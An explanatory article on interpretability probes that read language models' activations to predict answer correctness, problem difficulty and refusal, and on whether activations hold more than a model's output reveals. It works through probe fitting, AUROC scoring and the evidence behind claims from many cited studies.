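# Unexplained internal signals that predict what AI systems do, and the risks of relying on them

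## What is an unexplained internal signal, and how is one found?

An unexplained internal signal is a pattern in the numbers inside a neural network that predicts some outcome, although nobody yet knows what the pattern represents or how it arises. The outcome might be whether a language model's answer will be right, or whether the model will refuse a request. Researchers find such signals by recording the numbers while the network runs and then searching for a combination of them that goes with the outcome. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can observe and alter the internal state of an artificial network directly, which is an advantage over brain science. It is still hard to know what the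 numbers represent, because people design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns from it.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

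Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another: the vector for "bat" may start out with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The other part, a feed-forward network (MLP for short), transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it, so the vector at any position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the sum after layer ℓ as

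h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the two parts of layer k added.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and computes 2,048 numbers per position at each layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) stored 29 of these lists for each question given to the model, one for the input and one for each layer, or about 59,000 numbers per question. All of them came from the last position of the prompt. Each position in these models can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its answer from that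 position, so a prediction based on these activations can be made before the model has written anything.

### Making a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The rest of this section uses the example of a probe that predicts wrong answers. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, built one for computer code, using a model whose activations have 2,560 numbers per position.

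To get labelled inputs, Di Cicco first gave the model 444 programming tasks, ran the code it wrote against each task's unit tests, and recorded y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail. The model passed 178 tasks and failed 266. For each task, Di Cicco also stored h, the activation at the last position of the prompt.

The probe itself is one line:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.6, then w·h = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Adding b gives 0.5, so p is about 0.62. This is the probe's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and a low p is the warning of a wrong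 answer.

Fitting means searching for the w and b that make p high on the passes and low on the fails. The usual penalty is −log p for each pass and −log(1 − p) for each fail, which penalizes a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. Researchers generally add a penalty for large weights. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same formula to the options of multiple-choice questions, using 90% of the data for fitting and 10% for testing.

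The probe has to be tested on unseen tasks because success on the training tasks is not evidence that it can predict new ones. Di Cicco fitted the probe on about 355 tasks at a time, and each activation has 2,560 numbers. With more weights than examples, a weighted sum can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Di Cicco compressed the activations first, held back a fifth of the tasks, scored the probe only on those, and repeated the procedure over 50 random splits.

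A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one with the best test score has used the test cases to choose the layer, which can inflate that score. Di Cicco avoided this by choosing the layer within the training portion of each split. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) chose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty on weights, again by cross-validation, in which different parts of the training data take turns as a trial test. Kazei, who took the best of 29 layers, warns that margins of a couple of points can come from that selection alone.

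### Scoring a probe

The standard measure of how well a probe works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one makes six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

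AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Answers scored 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten, and no threshold for raising an alarm has to be chosen. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would misjudge two of the five answers. AUROC is more informative than plain accuracy when one outcome is more common. A rule that always predicts failure would be right on 60% of Di Cicco's tasks, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it gives every task the same prediction. Di Cicco's probe reached 0.881, which means it ordered about seven in eight pairs correctly, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

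### Directions and features

The weights w define a direction, a fixed set of weights over activations. Projecting an activation onto a direction, which here means computing w·h, gives a score. There is a simpler way to get one. Average the activations of all the inputs the model went on to answer rightly, average those it went on to answer wrongly, and subtract:

d = mean(h for right answers) − mean(h for wrong answers)

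The score is then d·h, which requires no fitting. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe how Cencerrado and colleagues looked for a correctness direction this way.

The two recipes can give quite different directions from the same data. When Kazei separated refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's direction and the difference of means were 63 degrees apart. The difference of means runs from the centre of one group to the centre of the other and ignores how widely each group scatters. In Kazei's data, the wrong answers scattered most along roughly that same line, so the fitted probe relied more on other directions, along which individual cases overlapped less. What a paper calls "the refusal direction" can therefore depend on the recipe used to find it.

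A feature is a direction or unit in activations that people take to represent one property, but definitions vary. Barez and colleagues use the word only for structures that both predict a concept and affect related behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any subspace of the activations and leave the meaning of that subspace to be established separately.

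A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It finds candidate directions without needing labels, but people or another model must then name each feature by looking at the inputs that strongly activate it. The usual rationale for sparse autoencoders is that networks pack more features into an activation than the activation has numbers, but Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

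### Where the label comes from

Activations don't come with labels saying what they represent. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probing requires a labelling function, a rule that assigns each input its label, so a probe can find only what the experimenter was already looking for. If Di Cicco had replaced the column of passes and fails with one recording whether the prompt exceeded 300 tokens, the same code would have produced a probe for prompt length.

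The labelling rule also determines what "wrong" means, often in ways that aren't clear from the name. Di Cicco's model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so a sound solution that ran past the limit would count as a failure. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers as correct, wrong or refusals. Another grader, a Google model with web search, agreed with it well but not completely (0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) and was consistently stricter. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried two definitions of success on the same mathematics problems. For one small model, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 when success meant that a single answer was right, and 0.76 when it meant that the most common of five answers was right.

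Some signals may also have no correct name. Barez and colleagues allow that some concepts a network reuses across many contexts may have no natural description in human language. A probe trained with a familiar label could be detecting one of these concepts.

### Four claims about a signal

People who report a signal may be making any of four claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
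|---|---|---|
| The signal predicts | The score goes with the outcome | Scores on cases that played no part in the fitting |
| Its label is right | The score tracks the named property, and not something that varies with it | Cases in which the two come apart |
| The model uses it | Changing the signal changes what the model does | An intervention: altering activations on purpose and comparing behaviour |
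| Its mechanism is known | People can explain which parts of the network produce the signal, from what, and which parts act on it | Tracing through the components, with interventions to confirm the steps |

A signal is unexplained if it predicts what a model does but its label or mechanism is in doubt. For example, the probe for wrong answers could predict errors even if its label were wrong. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 factual questions, half about older events and half about events after the model's training data end. The model gets 40 of the older questions right and 10 of the newer ones. Suppose also that the fitted probe responds only to whether a question mentions a recent year, so it gives all the older questions the same score and all the newer ones a single lower score.

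This probe predicts well on 100 new questions with the same pattern. Pairing each of the 50 right answers with each of the 50 wrong ones gives 2,500 pairs. The probe ranks 1,600 pairs correctly and 100 incorrectly, and the other 800 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (1,600 + 400)/2,500 = 0.80.

The label is still false. On the older questions alone, the probe gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Kazei describes this problem and built a question set to expose it by adding obscure older facts that models often get wrong. On that set, using the activations of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over using the question alone.

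Nor need the model use the signal. To check, the researcher can remove the direction from each activation,

h′ = h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w

and let the model continue from h′. The probe's score is now the same for every question, because w·h′ = 0. If the model still gives the same answers, the test has found no sign that it relied on this direction; the year may be left over from earlier processing. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. Its researchers pushed a model's activations along a direction that predicts how hard a problem is. The push shifted the probe's readings at later layers, yet the model reasoned at the same length as before. A null result like this is weaker evidence than a change would be, since, as Barez and colleagues caution, the network may hold the same information in a second place.

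The mechanism is also unknown, although researchers can find which parts of the network contribute most to the score. The residual stream h_ℓ is a sum, so the score w·h_ℓ is also a sum, with one term for the input and one for each part of each layer. These terms don't show how the parts computed their contributions from the words of the question, or which later parts respond to them. A successful intervention would not show this either. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an edit to activations that makes a model refuse. The edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but other routes through the network could have the same effect, so it does not identify the mechanism of refusal.

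If removing the year direction did change the model's answers, the model would be using the signal, but "will be wrong" would still be an inaccurate name for it.

Published work often blurs these differences. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports, for instance when researchers write that a model "encodes" a property after a probe has only predicted it. They note that such verbs may just be convention in the field, so the figure counts claims that could be misread rather than findings that are wrong. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to suggest which parts of a network matter for a concept, and then confirming the suggestion by other means. They accept that a signal that only correlates with the outcome may sometimes be good enough, as long as the correlation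 also holds in the cases where people plan to rely on it.

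## Which outcomes can be predicted from a model's activations?

Most published probes predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. Researchers have also tried to predict whether a document supplied with a question will help the model answer it, and whether an image classifier will accurately classify unfamiliar kinds of images. The significance of these results depends on the baseline they are compared with, because a question's wording alone is often enough to predict a good deal about its difficulty.

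### The first correctness probes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. This score is called P(IK), for "I know". Even when the models were trained for this only on trivia, the score helped to separate the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't in arithmetic, story completion and code, but on these new tasks it did not match how often the model was right.

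Kadavath and colleagues also raised the possibility that the score reflects how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. That doubt still applies to this work. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that the models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's, which suggests that the score reflects more than general difficulty.

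In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and searched for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1. They added a penalty to keep the method from simply giving both versions 0.5. They reasoned that few properties other than truth would be consistent in this way. However, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method must first remove the most prominent difference between the versions, their wording, and that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge either.

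Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, probed the activations of statements already in the text. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, then showed that a probe's accuracy in predicting errors depends heavily on its position. A probe can read the activation at the end of the question, at the end of the answer, or at the key words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions given to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, these positions gave AUROCs of 0.76, 0.71 and 0.85, respectively. The best score computed from the model's output probabilities reached 0.75, though how much activations improve on output confidence in general needs closer testing. Orgad and colleagues also predicted the type of error, such as whether a model asked the same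 question many times keeps giving one wrong answer or gives many different ones.

Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. On tasks that need different skills from the ones the probes were trained on, they did no better than output probabilities, and sometimes worse. The researchers concluded that there is no universal signal of truthfulness.

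Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) found similar results more recently in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*. They used probes to predict answer errors from the activations of Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, just before it began each answer. Probes trained on one collection of medical questions averaged an AUROC of 0.62 on that collection and 0.56 on others. For questions about a supplied passage, the figures were 0.76 and 0.71. Probes trained on one kind of question and tested on the other did no better than guessing (0.50 in one direction and 0.49 in the other).

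The researchers then trained a probe on eight medical collections and tested it on the ninth, where it scored 0.63. Using only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each activation, picked at random, raised the score to 0.68. The best method of choosing the 250 raised it only to 0.69. A probe trained on all the numbers had probably fitted topics and writing styles specific to its training collections.

### Predicting success before the answer begins

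Lugoloobi and colleagues made the most detailed study of whether a model's success can be predicted before it writes anything. They tested models on school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH, AIME and AMC) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The models included several small ones from the Qwen2.5 family and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. At higher settings, it writes more working before it answers. Their probes used activations at the fixed tokens that chat software inserts between the user's question and the reply.

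The AMC problems come with a human difficulty score, estimated from the results of the secondary-school students who sat the competition. For each model, the researchers added a second score for the same problems, the model's own success rate:

ŝ = (number of correct answers)/K

The number of attempts, K, was 50 for the Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS. The researchers fitted one probe to each score and measured Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the scores. This correlation is 1 when both put the problems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

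The probes predicted difficulty for humans with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, with correlations of 0.64 for both Qwen mathematics models. For GPT-OSS, the correlation was 0.58 at low effort, 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high.

The strongest simple baseline was TF-IDF, which describes a prompt by its words and gives the most weight to words that are rare in other prompts. It reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate. Predictions from activations scored about 0.09 to 0.15 higher for human difficulty and 0.15 to 0.19 higher for success rate. Part of the decline for GPT-OSS may come from the labels. A success rate over five attempts can take only six values, and at high effort the model solves 84% of the AMC problems by majority vote, so there are few differences in success rate to rank.

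The researchers also fitted probes to a yes-or-no outcome, whether the most common of five answers was right. For GPT-OSS, the AUROC averaged over three sets of mathematics problems fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. TF-IDF fell too, from 0.68 to 0.58. The separate results, with AMC added, show where the decline comes from:

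| Problem set | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

The probe got no worse on MATH, the dataset behind the accuracy figures. Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where GPT-OSS at high effort got only two of the 30 problems wrong, so the 0.375 depends entirely on how the probe ranked those two. AMC and GSM8K have far more problems, so the drops there are better evidence that more reasoning makes success harder to predict.

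A small nonlinear network reached an average of 0.76, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at high effort but that a weighted sum no longer captures it. The improvement in the average also comes from AIME, since the nonlinear network did worse than the weighted sum on MATH and GSM8K.

For code, the probes predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass the tests. The probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, slightly above TF-IDF at 0.86. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, predictions from the prompt's words were slightly better than predictions from the activations (0.83 against 0.81).

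### A kind of difficulty that nobody has described

Problems that are hard for GPT-OSS are not always hard for students. As reasoning effort rose, the correlation between the probe's predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every level of effort, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. However, GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

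The probe predicts success, but prompt length, individual words and human difficulty do not each fully account for its accuracy, and nobody has said what signal it uses. The signal could be how often similar problems appeared in training, how many steps a solution needs, or whether the problem requires an operation the model does badly. It could also be a mixture that varies between problem sets. Some evidence supports a mixture. With GPT-OSS at low effort, a probe fitted on GSM8K scored only 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one fitted on MATH itself.

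Lugoloobi and colleagues call this difficulty "model-specific", but comparing a model with students can't fully establish that, because difficulty shared by all language models but not by people would produce the same results. It would help to test whether a probe predicts its own model's failures better than it predicts those of another equally capable model, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK).

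Such a signal may also reflect the question more than the particular attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this with Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The paper compared predictions from activations partway through each response with those of a TF-IDF classifier that used only the text. In one version of the analysis, the activations had an advantage of 0.131 across all responses. Comparing only responses to the same question, to hold difficulty fixed, reduced the advantage to 0.044, with a 95% interval that included zero. The paper also tested a probe for predicting which multiple-choice option a response would end with. For pairs of responses that gave different answers to the same question, the probe matched the response's own option 54% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

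### Choosing which model to run

A prediction made before the answer can save money, because easy problems can go to cheap models. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a probe for each of five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DeepSeek model, and GPT-OSS at its three levels of effort. Each problem x went to the option i with the highest value of

p_i(x) − λc_i

where p_i(x) is the probe's estimate that option i will succeed, c_i is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

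On the 5,000 MATH problems, running GPT-OSS at high effort on every problem gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00. The router reached 92.1% for $12.56, a saving of almost 70%. But comparing it with high effort favors the router. Running every problem at medium effort, without a probe, gave 91.4% for $11.78, so the router gained 0.7 percentage points over medium effort for $0.78 more. Always picking the cheapest option that would succeed would have given 95.7% for $6.44, so routing had plenty of room to improve.

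On the 30 AIME problems, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort and cost about a third less. On GSM8K it had almost no benefit, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone was as accurate as the most expensive option and cost far less.

### Questions a model writes and documents it receives

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) looked for signs of failure partway through a solution. They paused a model while it worked on a mathematics problem and prompted it to write a question about its current step. Before a second model, usually a copy of the first, answered the question, a small nonlinear probe used the final-layer activations from before and after the question to predict how often the solution would end correctly.

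Their baseline was an earlier probe that read only the activation from before the question. On validation data, it explained 60% of the variation in success for Qwen3-1.7B and 58% for Qwen3-4B. The new probe explained 80% for both, but it also had more training examples and a different training target, so the question may not account for all of the improvement. On the test problems, the new probe's predictions had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.36 with success. For the same Qwen3 models, Luo and colleagues report Brier scores (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) of 0.12 to 0.16 in the main text but about 0.20 in the appendix. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25.

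The researchers then used the probe to decide when to intervene. When they combined it with an external model that grades reasoning steps, 51.4% of flagged cases were ones the model would otherwise have got wrong. The share was 29.7% with the probe alone, checking at fixed intervals, and 21.1% in a run that intervened almost indiscriminately, although that run used only MATH problems. The external grader therefore seems to have contributed much of the improvement. Answering the questions in flagged cases raised overall accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, so detecting likely errors did little to correct them.

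Activations also carry information about the documents people supply with a question. This matters because a bad document can make a model much less accurate. In *LLM Microscope* (2025), by Liu, Jain and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answered 71% of trivia questions correctly without a document, 89% with a correct document, and 36% when the researchers replaced the right answer in the document with a wrong one.

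To tell good documents from bad, they used a formula that needs no training on labelled examples:

Ψ = ECS − λ · PKS

ECS measures how similar the answer's activations are to those for the parts of the document that received the most attention. PKS measures how much the feed-forward networks change the model's provisional choice of next token, which the researchers take as a sign that the model is drawing on what it learned in training. Here λ only puts the two scores on the same scale.

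Averaged over four models, Ψ was higher for the correct document than for the altered one in 79% of cases. The baseline, asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with each document, favoured the correct document only about 20% of the time, though counting equal ratings as failures lowered that figure. When the alternative was an irrelevant document, Ψ succeeded in 84% of cases, and the better of two ways of asking the model succeeded in 79%. Ψ averages over the tokens of the answer, so it can't be calculated until the model has written one.

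Asking a model to rate its own answer can predict correctness better than probing its activations. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from raw activations at the first token of an answer. For Llama-3-8B on trivia, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.65, while the model's own ratings reached 0.78.

### Predicting how a whole network will fail

Activations can also help predict how well a network as a whole will perform on a new task. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. They varied the architecture, optimizer and training settings, and all the networks reached at least 88% test accuracy. To measure how useful each network's activations were for unfamiliar classes, they froze the network, fitted a new linear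 classifier to its activations for CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and recorded the classifier's accuracy.

The predictors came only from activations for the original images. The activations for all images of one class form a cloud of points, which the researchers described with three quantities. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. The effective radius R is its width. The effective utility Ψ (unrelated to the Ψ of Liu and colleagues) runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network compresses the clouds in ways that do little to separate them. With P classes, the three are related by

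N = P · D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

where N is the number of dimensions needed for the classes to stay separable, with at least even odds, after a random projection. A smaller D makes N smaller, so tightly compressed clouds make the original classes easier to separate. Yet networks with smaller D tended to do worse on the new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on too few features, ones that suit the original classes but not others.

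Across the five architectures on a conference poster by Chou and colleagues, D's correlation with accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. For training accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.76.

They also applied the finding to ready-made networks from PyTorch, a widely used software library that offers two versions of many networks. The second version is always more accurate on ImageNet, the large image collection used to train them. The researchers instead chose the version with higher D and Ψ, and tested this rule on nine other image collections. It

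picked the better version in 92 of 126 cases (73%), compared with 37% when choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

However, the simpler rule of always choosing the first version does almost as well. It would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%) without using any activations. The geometric rule's advantage of seven cases comes entirely from WideResNet-50-2, the only architecture in this comparison for which it did not choose the first version.

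The prediction also depends on how the new data differ from the original data. When the classes stayed the same but the images were corrupted, for example by added noise or altered brightness, the geometric pattern no longer held. Test accuracy on the original images was then the best predictor, though it didn't always work.

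## Do the activations reveal more than the model's output does?

Researchers often say that results like those in the previous section show that language models contain information their output doesn't reveal. Testing this requires deciding what counts as output. A model's output includes both the words it writes and the probability it gives to every possible next token, which can be read without looking at its inner layers. A probe can therefore be more accurate than the written answer without adding any information to those probabilities.

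*Revealing economic facts* (2025), a typical comparison of activations with written answers, fitted linear models to language models' activations to estimate economic statistics. The linear models often needed only a few dozen labelled examples to beat the figures that the language models wrote, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Part of such an advantage can come from the labels, which let a fitted model correct figures that are consistently too high or too low. The paper partly answers this objection by showing that linear models also beat the written figures for statistics on which the researchers had no labels. The language models' output probabilities may still have contained the better estimate.

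### Defining hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the claim precise enough to test. They define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. Take a question with some correct answers and some plausible wrong ones, and any method S that uses the model to score an answer. The model's knowledge of that question, according to S, is

K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

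K is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

One example question for Gemma-2-9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There were two correct candidates (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probability of writing the answer was 0.761 for BMW and only 0.012 for Volvo, and this score ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. A second external score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to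 "True" when it is shown a candidate answer and asked whether it is correct. It ranked five pairs correctly. A probe ranked all eight correctly. It gave Volvo only a 0.08 chance of being right, but that was higher than its score for any wrong answer, and K depends only on the order.

The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on facts about other people and companies, so it could not succeed by memorizing the answers. The probe had a higher K than all three external scores for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40% across the three models (57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama). In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, it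 was 12.5%.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The probe is less useful in practice because it can only choose among answers the model writes. Using it to choose among the sampled answers gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer and 22.3% for the most probable sample. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but a deployed system doesn't have the reference answer to add.

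The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. P(True) was the best in every setting, and it is the main reason the gap for Llama is small. A better way of questioning the model might shrink the gap further. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the external scores did not. But the researchers tried only one kind of internal score, and a better one could widen the gap.

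### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for where a correct judgement is lost between a model's inner layers and its answer. They gave models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added negation or two swapped names. The items came from 30 patterns of argument, each written out for 20 topics, and the researchers always tested a probe on a pattern left out of its training.

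Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its 18th layer reached an AUROC of 0.96. Judged by these two numbers alone, the model seems to have computed the correct answers without giving them in its output.

The researchers then examined the output more closely. Before a model computes probabilities, it has a raw score for each token, known as a logit. They took the difference between two of these scores:

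m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES when this margin m is above zero and NO when it is below. The margin requires no probe or training, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.89 because valid conclusions tended to get higher margins than altered ones. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so a model forced to choose would have answered YES every time.

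Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an altered one has 2.5. The model answers YES to both because both margins are positive. The researchers fitted a threshold of 2.93, and subtracting it leaves 0.47 and −0.43, so the answers become YES and NO. They fitted this one number on 29 patterns of argument and tested it on the 30th, repeating this for each pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, but that requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

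Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%, and seems to work in much the same way. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero but barely changed its AUROC. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the reasoning probably adds computation rather than just shifting the threshold.

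The probe succeeded partly because many altered conclusions sound implausible on their own, without any check of the logic. With the premises removed from the input, a probe still scored 0.82, compared with 0.96 when they were present. When the edit kept the same words and only swapped who did what, the scores were 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the probe did depend on the premises for those items.

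### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than guessing. The AUROCs of the margin and of a probe tell them apart:

| Situation | Margin | Probe | What would recover the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold on the margin |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to activations |
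| Absent | Low | About equally low | Neither |

On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated, but its activations also held some information that its output did not reveal. The probe's lead over the margin measures that hidden part at 0.076 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096).

The researchers built a second task to test whether the method could also show that information was absent. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model must judge whether a stated final position is right. Every false position was the true end of another path, so the position alone did not indicate the answer. The model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin reached 0.54 and a linear probe reached 0.58, so neither recovered much information about whether the position was right. A more complex probe might still succeed.

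On the maze task, with only two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe reached 0.70. This result is closer to concealment than to miscalibration. The difference of 0.118 is larger than any on the logic task, but the paper's summary leaves it out and gives a range of 0.008 to 0.076 for the concealed part.

The low end of that range comes from larger models on the logic task. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the margin reached 0.98 and the probe 0.99. For the 4B model, the probe was right on 95.0% of items and the model itself on 93.2%. The probe corrected 52 of the model's 82 errors, which implies it was wrong on about 30 items the model had answered correctly.

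Larger models had problems other than a shifted threshold. The 8B model gave 113 responses containing neither YES nor NO. When the researchers replaced meaningful words with the letters A and B, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The margin ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, so no threshold could fix it, although reversing its sign would.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. Their evidence supports this for their own tasks, but a shifted threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares answers to the same question and adding a constant to every score leaves their order unchanged. That gap corresponds to the difference between 0.89 and 0.96 on the logic task, which remains after removing the threshold problem. The difference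 may well be larger for obscure facts than for short logical arguments, but neither study tested both.

### Which output should a probe have to beat?

How much activations seem to add depends heavily on which output score they are compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 multiple-choice questions to compute a direction, the difference between the mean activations of the correct and wrong options. To answer a new question, they picked the option whose activation had the highest projection onto this direction.

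Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method beat the output baseline by 10 to 32 percentage points on school science questions. It beat the baseline by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using a direction computed from TruthfulQA examples. The researchers concluded that the models' internal representations contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect.

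The output baseline was the average log-probability of the words in each option. This measures how likely the model is to write those words, which depends on phrasing as well as truth. Gekhman and colleagues had found that scores of this kind performed worse than P(True) in every setting they tried. The activations might therefore have had a smaller advantage over a stronger baseline, such as P(True) or asking the model to choose a lettered option.

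Armstrong and colleagues found no advantage from using the direction outside multiple choice. When they used it to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attributed the lack of advantage to the difference between short answer options and the longer sentences that models write.

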